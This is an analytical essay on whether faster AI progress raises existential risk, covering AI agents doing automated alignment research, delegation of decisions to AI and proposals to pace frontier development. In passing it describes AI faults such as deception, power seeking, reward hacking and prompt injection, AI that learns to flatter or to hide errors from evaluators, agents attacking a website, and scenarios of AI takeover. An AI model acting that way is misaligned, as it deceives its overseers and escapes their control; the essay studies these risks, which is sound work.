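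| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it has the information to recognise as false |
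| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not |
| Reward hacking | Scores well without doing what the user wanted |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another AI system checked the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results and built on one another's work. They were not allowed to use the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model less capable.

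Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, depending on the fault. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. However, Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

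Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' winning score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour, so a company could afford to run many agents even if each was somewhat worse than a person.

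In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that closed 65% of the gap. Anthropic's full training closed 72% in the released version. This gives some reason to hope that each AI system can help make a more capable successor safe.

These experiments were fast because each attempt took half an hour and ended in a score. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious faults may appear only when an AI system works alone for days, and that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. If so, AI would speed up the response less than the danger, even in a field where the work behind both is done mostly on computers.

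Companies also have to choose to use AI for safety, because an AI that can do either safety research or capabilities research will speed up whichever one its company assigns it. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra points out that none of them has committed to moving a specific amount of AI labour to safety once AI research speeds up.

### When there is no answer to check

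In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute explain why research may be much harder to automate when its results can't be clearly scored. Before a company uses a more powerful system, it has to estimate whether the system is safe. It can't safely test this by giving the system real power, so it relies on indirect evidence such as honesty tests. Experts may misjudge this evidence, and AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

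Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose a dangerous system has a 10% chance of passing each of three safety tests. If the tests are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of passing all three. If the same AI designed all three tests and overlooked the same weakness each time, the chance could be close to 10%. A company could therefore report every test result correctly and still badly underestimate the danger.

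In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. But a company that wrongly concluded a powerful AI system was safe might discover its error only after losing control of the system. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen even if the AIs doing the research were not trying to sabotage it. Automated research could therefore produce convincing answers much sooner without speeding up the arrival of reliable ones.

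Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He suggests first automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, doing a huge amount of it, and using the results to help automate the rest. The August study is evidence that the first step can work.

### Forecasts in half an hour

AI forecasts could provide earlier warnings. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. In September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

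Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July result because the institute compared new AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to revise them. Good Judgment also notes that in earlier tests, an AI model's forecasts almost exactly followed the prediction-market prices it was shown. An AI system that copies market prices cannot provide earlier warning than the prices themselves. Good Judgment works with human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute itself admits that its comparison grows less reliable with time.

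A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI can do a week's worth of his research in half an hour.

But governments often need to know how a policy would change the outcome, which is harder to forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. No one has shown that AI can forecast decades ahead, either. Top forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so their warnings may be least reliable about the technology that is shortening the time to respond.

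Somebody also has to act on the forecasts. Preseen's co-founder says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are the quickest buyers, because they move fast when they think they can make money. A rival company, Mantic, has worked for the British government.

### Drafting and bargaining

AI can draft a bill in minutes, but drafting is seldom the slow part of lawmaking. Trahan and Obernolte wrote their AI safety bill quickly, but it then stalled in Congress. Much of the EU's delay in enforcing its AI Act came after the final vote.

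Faster negotiation would save more time. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that automated negotiation could help AI companies and countries reach agreements. AI systems could compare thousands of possible deals and find one that both sides prefer to no deal. Researchers at Forethought have also discussed automated arms inspection, in which a machine would check whether a country was keeping its promises without revealing the country's secrets.

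Such an inspector might have helped the 1963 negotiators include underground tests in their treaty, but only if each side believed that the other had not tampered with the machine. AI tools for cooperation could also help people collude against the public. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt et al., 2026) proposes several tools for coordination and for checking compliance, but these proposals are not evidence that rival governments would use such tools.

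### Which problems can wait for better AI?

If AI will soon be much better than people at solving problems, working on most of them now may seem wasteful. On this view, superintelligence will either escape human control, in which case nothing else matters, or remain safe and solve the other problems for us. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this reasoning for some problems. Searching by hand for new drugs makes less sense if AI will soon do it far better, and dangers from nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough for better AI to help.

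MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that other problems cannot wait, some because they will arrive before AI can solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country. The group would then control superintelligence once it existed, so nobody else could use it to restore the old government.

Some chances to act also disappear early. Countries are already setting the first rules for autonomous weapons, and those rules may influence how many they build later. The last major agreement on outer space has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, so a new one could still be in force when AI makes it possible to settle other planets.

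Other work takes years because people need time to set up institutions, learn a subject or replace a leader. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the American president's current term will still have more than a year to run, so even the best advice would have to reach whoever already held office.

Some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence, because the winner would have little reason to share. For example, the United States and China could each guarantee the other 20% of the wealth and power that superintelligence brings. Each may prefer this to a 20% chance of having everything, because the first fifth of that wealth and power is worth far more to it than the last.

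If people manage to postpone a problem, better AI could help with it later. For example, countries could agree not to send settlement craft beyond the Solar System for now and use AI to work out fair rules in the meantime.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose several kinds of preparation:

- build AI tools that check claims, make forecasts and advise politicians
- let civil servants use the best AI systems, and train them before an emergency
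- decide how AI should behave in a crisis, such as when a president gives an order that may be unconstitutional
- agree on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers
- help responsible and competent people into positions of power
- spread data centres and chip production among democracies, and keep access to frontier AI broad
- start work on rules for resources in space and on possible rights for digital minds
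- train specialists in each of the main dangers

They also discuss ways of slowing an intelligence explosion. Most of this preparation would have little downside if the explosion never happened. But some of it is contentious, because people disagree about which leaders would act responsibly, and wider access to frontier AI could also help attackers.

### What AI cannot hurry

Consent takes time because people have to understand a proposal and make up their minds. AI could explain a treaty to all voters and answer their questions, and might predict how they would vote. But a government that acted on those predictions would not have their consent, and voters would lose the chance to hear each other's arguments and change their minds.

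**Elections** usually follow a set schedule. The new American Congress, for example, does not take office until January 2027. A country can change its election dates, but a government that could do so whenever it declared an emergency might use that power to stay in office.

**Trust between rivals** grows when each sees the other keep its promises, which can take years. AI can draft treaties overnight, but it can't make trust build faster. Better inspection would reduce the need for trust, which makes it one of the more valuable things AI could offer.

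Physical trials take time because researchers have to wait for effects in people's bodies. To find out whether a vaccine works, they usually wait until enough volunteers have caught the disease to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers. Recruiting more volunteers can shorten this wait, and AI could save time by choosing better vaccines to test, so that fewer trials fail.

**Legal notice periods** are easier to shorten. The Food and Drug Administration must give 15 days' notice of a vaccine meeting. If technology moved 100 times faster, that notice would use up all the time the table allows for steps that stay slow. A patients' group with good AI tools might read a long application in an hour and need much less notice, but people would still have to hear about the meeting and decide whether to object.

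### Letting AI decide

Governments and companies could save much more time by letting AI make the decisions. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that developers already face this choice with automated safety research. Checking everything AI does slows the work down, but people who stop checking may give AI the power to take over.

Requiring a person to approve each decision does not solve this problem. An official who approves 100 decisions in an eight-hour day has just under five minutes for each. If AI sends her 1,000, she has 29 seconds. She can still reject one, but she cannot understand most of what she signs. She might remain legally in charge long after she had lost any real influence.

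Human judgement is often poor, and AI might sometimes decide better as well as faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials often choose advisers for loyalty, and might follow AI advice only when it suits them. An AI adviser could also learn to flatter them. So leaving decisions to people does not guarantee that they will think carefully.

How much people delegate to AI should depend on whether they could undo a mistake. If an AI system wrongly takes a government website offline, officials can restore it after a few hours of inconvenience. Nobody can undo a nuclear strike, and people might never recover control of an army they handed to AI. Irreversible decisions like these most need human judgement, but in a crisis they may also leave the least time for it.

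## Does faster progress raise or lower the total risk?

Faster progress gives people less time to respond to each danger, which makes them more likely to respond too late. But it may also shorten the time people spend exposed to existing dangers, such as nuclear war. If humanity is in a technological bottleneck, getting through it quickly could be the safest course.

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an investment firm focused on AI, make the most serious version of this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). They conclude that the rate of technological progress with the lowest existential risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

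### Adding up the danger

The hazard rate, written δ, is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative hazard, *X*, which determines the chance that humanity never suffers the catastrophe:

*X* = ∫ δ d*t*, and the chance of survival = e^(−*X*)

For example, if the hazard rate is 1% a year for 50 years and zero afterwards, *X* is 0.5. The chance of survival is then 61%, and the chance of catastrophe is 39%. (It is less than 50% because a civilisation can end only once.)

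Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. If technology advances at speed *v*, it takes a time of d*A*/*v* to cross a small stretch d*A*. Putting this in place of d*t* gives

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*)/*v* d*A*

The world passes through the same levels of technology at any speed. If it moves twice as fast, it spends half as long at each level, so *X* halves. In the example, the dangerous period shrinks to 25 years, *X* falls to 0.25, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 39% to 22%.

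People living through the acceleration might not notice the benefit, because more dangerous technology would arrive sooner and the yearly risk could rise even while the total risk fell.

On the same assumptions, stopping progress is the worst choice. The hazard rate would stay constant, so *X* would grow without limit and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

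If no future technology ever makes the world safe, the total risk *X* is infinite at any ordinary speed of progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner infer that a temporary acceleration cannot then reduce humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely, because it is already zero. But by that measure, a catastrophe next century is no worse than one in the distant future. At a constant hazard rate of one in 10,000 a year, humanity would last 10,000 years on average, which most people would much prefer to lasting only a hundred.

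A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises the related objection that if the risk is low today and would become very high before falling, it might be better to stop advancing. If passing through the dangerous period would add 3 to *X*, the chance of catastrophe in that period would be 95%. At a risk of one in 10,000 a year, a world that stopped advancing would take 30,000 years to run the same risk.

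### State risk and step risk

The formula above describes what Bostrom calls state risk, which accumulates with the time spent at a level of technology. Two hostile countries with nuclear missiles run a state risk, because every extra year gives them another chance to start a war by mistake. Step risk comes from moving to the next level of technology. Bostrom introduced the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*, and Ord calls step risk "transition risk", according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

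The first atomic bomb test was a step in technological development. If it could have ignited the atmosphere, delaying it would have helped only if scientists had used the time to check their calculations or decide against the test.

AI can create both state risk and step risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) treats a company's use of its current model as a source of state risk and the training of a stronger one as a source of step risk.

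If the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress, so that δ = *c* · *v*, the speed cancels out:

*X* = ∫ *c* · *v*/*v* d*A* = ∫ *c* d*A*

Moving twice as fast doubles the risk per year but halves the number of years. The total risk stays the same, so neither speeding up nor slowing down helps. A permanent halt can still be safe because it avoids the risky step entirely.

Speed itself adds risk when the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with speed. If the hazard rate is proportional to *v*², doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk and halves the time, so *X* doubles. This could happen if two experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after the other, perhaps because the same few experts have to supervise both, or because nobody can use what went wrong in the first to improve the second.

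### How fast is too fast?

Real progress probably involves all of these risks. Suppose that at today's speed, state risk contributes 0.5 to *X*, step risk contributes 0.2, and a speed-sensitive part contributes 0.1. If technology then moves *s* times faster, and the speed-sensitive part grows in proportion to *s*,

*X* = 0.5/*s* + 0.2 + 0.1 · *s*

The table shows the result for several speeds. The last column replaces the 0.1 with 0.02 and leaves everything else the same.

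| Speed | State risk | Step risk | Speed-sensitive part | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the speed-sensitive part starts at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 71% | 70% |
| Today's | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 55% | 51% |
| 2 times | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 48% | 39% |
| 5 times | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 55% | 33% |
| 10 times | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 71% | 36% |

A tenfold acceleration raises the chance of catastrophe from 55% to 71% with the larger speed-sensitive part, but lowers it from 51% to 36% with the smaller one. These numbers are invented, but in general the model implies that moving *s* times faster raises the total risk if the speed-sensitive part, measured at today's speed, is greater than the state risk divided by *s*. In this example, the threshold for a tenfold acceleration is 0.05.

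In the first case, the safest speed is about 2.2 times today's, and half today's speed is as dangerous as ten times today's. Someone could therefore consistently welcome a doubling of speed and fear a tenfold acceleration.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes a similar point from the 2025 version of the paper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest growth rate can be finite if speed adds to the risk, but that it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The newsletter concludes that risk "is outrun". In the table, this is true only up to the safest growth rate, beyond which faster growth increases the risk.

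### Do richer societies buy more safety?

Humanity can reach safety only if the hazard rate eventually falls. Thorstad objected that consumption was the source of risk in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model, technology itself makes the world more dangerous, and the world becomes safer only if people give up some consumption to protect themselves. The two believe this answers Thorstad's objection.

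Let *A* be the most a society could consume with its technology, and let *x* be the fraction it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, by spending on protection or by banning risky products. The hazard rate is

δ = *d* · *A*^α · *x*^β

where *d* is a constant and β is larger than α. In their illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If *A* doubles and people consume the same fraction as before, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep their old standard of living and spend the whole gain on safety, *x* halves and so does the hazard rate.

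As in the 2020 model, societies put more effort into safety as they grow richer, so the hazard rate rises and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an **existential risk Kuznets curve**, after a similar curve economists use for pollution in growing economies.

The fall must be fast enough to keep *X* finite. In the model, whether it is depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being when γ is 1, and less than the previous doubling when γ is higher. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 in their illustration.

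In one model, the annual risk of existential catastrophe is set at 0.1% today. It rises for about 25 years and then falls, in the long run by roughly 0.4% of its value each year. Humanity's chance of survival in this model is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, even with ideal policies. A modest increase in the risks from rushing could easily cancel out this gain.

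The model assumes that a planner chooses *x* as well as possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow the planner to be considerably impatient, but it must still recognise each danger, weigh it correctly and act without delay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that the Kuznets curve may fail if something, such as a lack of coordination, prevents people from making the effort to reduce risk.

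Good policy can help even when danger grows faster than the speed of progress does. A society that faces several risky experiments at once has more reason to protect itself, and some safeguards protect against all of them. Monitoring sewage for new diseases, for instance, costs the same whether one laboratory or ten might have an accident. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model overstates how much safety effort people can share.

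They also say that their result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technology. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. Someone who cites the paper in favour of faster AI but opposes strict regulation is therefore rejecting much of what makes faster growth safer in the model.

### When safety takes time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner provide an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Suppose that protective institutions improve with the passing years, regardless of how fast technology moves, so that the hazard rate is

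δ = *A*/(1 + *t*)²

If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, *X* is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving. If technology speeds up and grows as (1 + *t*) to the power of 1.5, it grows too fast for institutions to keep it safe, so *X* becomes infinite and a catastrophe is certain.

This is a mathematical version of the argument about shrinking time. Its proponents are in effect claiming that the part of the risk that depends on speed is large. It might be large because rushed responses fail, or because how much people learn about safety depends on how much time passes, however fast AI advances.

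In the earlier example, halving the response window raised the chance of a late response from 20% to 70%. If one late response in ten leads to an existential catastrophe, the risk from each dangerous invention is 2% at today's speed and 7% at double the speed, which is three and a half times as high.

At ten times the speed, every response is late and the risk is 10%, the maximum in this example because no more responses are left to fail. Doubling the speed could therefore do more harm than the simple formula suggests, while increasing an already very high speed might do less. If Vinge was right that governments would fail to stop the race however long they had, speed would not make their failure more likely.

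The evidence is mixed on how much safety depends on calendar time rather than technological progress. AI agents have corrected well-understood faults in other AI systems within two days, so some safety knowledge can grow as fast as technology. Holding elections and building trust between rivals take much longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a slowdown reduces total risk only if there is a policy failure severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. People who worry that acceleration leaves too little time think such a failure is likely, because governments would not be able to choose good policies fast enough.

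### How much risk is growth worth?

Even if faster AI raises existential risk, some people might accept that for greater wealth. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) examines this choice. In its simplest model, a society decides how many years to use AI before giving it up permanently. Each year of use makes people richer but carries a chance of extinction.

Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, since 10% divided by 1% is ten. Jones starts with a ratio of about six. If γ is 1, the ratio takes 40 years to reach ten. By then incomes have risen more than 50-fold, and the chance that AI has killed everyone is about one in three. The Digital Speaker's *AI: The Double-Edged Sword of Progress* also reports this result.

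Few people would knowingly take that gamble, and a small change in the assumptions makes the society far more cautious. If γ is 2, people who are already comfortable have little reason to risk death for much higher incomes. The society's best choice is then to stop after only four and a half years, when incomes have risen by 57% and the chance of extinction is about 4%.

Jones's result is about how far to go with AI, not how fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner classify the danger in his model as a pure step risk, so reaching the same stopping point sooner would leave the total risk unchanged. An extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, also considers when to pause before using AI. According to an August 2025 correction, a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing was best.

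### Deaths during a delay

The case for taking risks is stronger if AI could lengthen lives, because people would then be risking years of life to gain more of them. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which includes old age and the diseases that come with it. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who maintain that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom replied that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 445*.

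About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise prevent nearly all later deaths. If we count only the survival of people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that chance to below about 19.4%. A smaller improvement would save fewer people on average than would die during the delay.

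That standard is not very demanding at first if safety research is going well, but it becomes harder to meet once researchers have found the easiest improvements. So on this view, a short delay may be much better than a long one.

Bostrom's own models also include quality of life, how much people discount the future, and whether to give priority to those who are worse off. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). A year's pause would lead to about the same number of deaths whenever it happens, so it should come when it improves safety the most, which may be late, when researchers have the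 actual system to study.

His conclusion depends on a person-affecting view, which here counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also cares about everyone who might live in the future would consider extinction a far greater loss, and would accept a delay for a much smaller gain in safety. For that person, the main drawback of waiting a year is another year of other existential risks. If superintelligence would end those risks, and they amount to 0.1% a year, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the 20% risk by just 0.08 percentage points. Under the person-affecting view, the reduction must be about 0.6 points, so a one-year delay that cut the risk from 20% to 19% would be worthwhile under both views.

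In a note to the forum version of his paper, Bostrom says he had planned to study which timing would minimise existential risk but left this for future work. He adds that other important factors would affect the best date for launching superintelligence. For example, if doctors found another way to slow ageing, fewer people would die during a delay, so the best date could be much later.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the acceleration he thinks Bostrom supports "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In Bostrom's calculation, people like Häggström are likely to gain from superintelligence, but the size of the gain depends on the risk of catastrophe and how much a delay would reduce that risk. People disagree greatly about both.

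### Speeding up AI alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central result assumes that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up together. They warn that it doesn't apply when only some technologies speed up. They suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging technology that makes pathogens easier to engineer could reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Bostrom calls this approach **differential technological development**, which means trying to get protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against.

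Suppose people will learn to make a terrible pathogen in ten years and to stop it in fifteen. During the five years in between, the hazard rate is 2% a year. The table shows what happens if progress on the two technologies speeds up by different amounts.

| Work on the pathogen | Work on protection | Time without protection | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | Today's speed | 5 years | 9.5% |
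| 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 6 months | 1% |
| 10 times faster | 2 times faster | 6½ years | 12% |
| Today's speed | 2 times faster | None | 0% |

In the third row, protection arrives in half the time, yet people are in more danger than if nothing had sped up. General acceleration is very helpful in this example, but doubling the speed of only protective research helps more.

*AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, applies the shorter-exposure argument to AI. It argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of twenty leaves less time for things to go wrong. This is right for state risk if the ten steps include everything needed for safety and all of it arrives in a quarter of the time. But if the early steps produce stronger models and the last ones require laws or treaties, faster AI research could make the danger start sooner without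 making it end sooner.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of a cutoff the companies are on. So an earlier arrival date does not by itself show that the risk has risen.

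AI might also speed up other technologies, which would bring its acceleration closer to the balanced kind that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect uneven gains, so protection could still fall behind the dangers. A slowdown could be unbalanced too. If a government slowed all AI research equally, it would delay tools for designing vaccines and finding security flaws along with the systems it feared.

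## Could slowing AI development lengthen the window?

If people cannot respond fast enough, they could try pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, including by temporary pauses. The delay needed depends on how fast the technology would otherwise move. In the invented example with a ten-year window and a six-year response, technology that moves twice as fast cuts the window to five years, so governments need a one-year delay. If it moves five times as fast, the window is two years and they need a four-year delay. The delay never has to exceed six years, the full length of the response, as long as people spend all of it responding.

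### From an open letter to a proposed ban

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to the American think tank IFP. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). So they were asking for the means to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown.

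In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make AI safer. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

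He thought the time had come because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and democracies to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has committed to letting the evaluators in. Amodei also insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants tighter restrictions on the chips it can buy (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

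On 30 November Amodei followed this with an outline for legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his proposals, which include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and a government power to block unsafe models. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

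Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. If everyone obeyed such a law, people could take as long as they liked to respond. But someone would have to decide how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligent, and the ban would do little good if another country built it anyway.

### How much time would a waiting period gain?

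Anthropic is trying out a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a decisive level of capability, so the waits would total 12 weeks.

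The wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would total 12 to 18 months over the same six generations, roughly matching his "extra year or two". This is an upper limit, because a company could continue its research with the previous model while it waited.

A compulsory wait between AI generations would rule out the runaway growth that Ord describes, because the gap could no longer shrink towards zero. But a 60-day minimum would allow up to six generations a year, each helping to build the next, so AI could still advance very quickly.

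Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So a delay can set a company back against its competitors and still gain society very little time.

Forecasters who expect an early takeoff want AI development slowed much more. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. It thinks American companies should resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without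 losing. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Amodei's plan could work if researchers are a year or two from knowing how, but if they are ten years away, it would only delay the danger.

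### Four rules for American companies

The AI Futures Project has proposed four ways the US government could control how fast US companies develop AI. It suggests starting with the simplest and moving on to rules that work better but are harder to administer.

| Rule | Example | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | They may stockpile training data for later |
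| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | Each company may run an existential risk of at most 1% a month | It depends on the judgement of assessors, whom companies will try to sway |

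Safety research is hard to regulate because much of it also makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results from the share of their resources reserved for safety. A company that secretly used those resources to improve its products would fund the work itself, but its competitors would benefit too. Companies might then keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%.

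In the long run, the group prefers the cap on risk, because it rewards companies for choosing safer designs as well as for going slowly. As an illustration, the group supposes that AI takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to beating top experts at virtually all tasks, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The cap might reduce this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. These figures are the group's own judgements. It admits that even a 1% risk per month is enormous. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

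Competition with China limits how long the United States could keep such rules in place. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped development, since much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. The United States could therefore gain about one year by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years or decades.

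The group's Plan A describes such an agreement. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only at audited sites. But in August 2026 the group's members gave median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding, so an agreement in 2029 could come too late.

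*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a way to pressure countries that refuse to join. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This could work only while a few countries control the supply of those chips.

### The case against slowing down

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that AI can be built safely with enough care. He also values speed for personal reasons, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A long enough delay to AI would mean more deaths of this kind.

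The US and Chinese governments, which matter most here, have shown little interest in a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected one because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The article also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the proposal as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. That suspicion is understandable, because Amodei asks China to accept both a slowdown and a shortage of chips. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Trump could also veto any pacing law the new Congress passed.

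Companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. While Anthropic was preparing its delay, Google released four new frontier models in about a month. If only the careful companies slow down, AI advances almost as fast as before, and the least careful company may take the lead.

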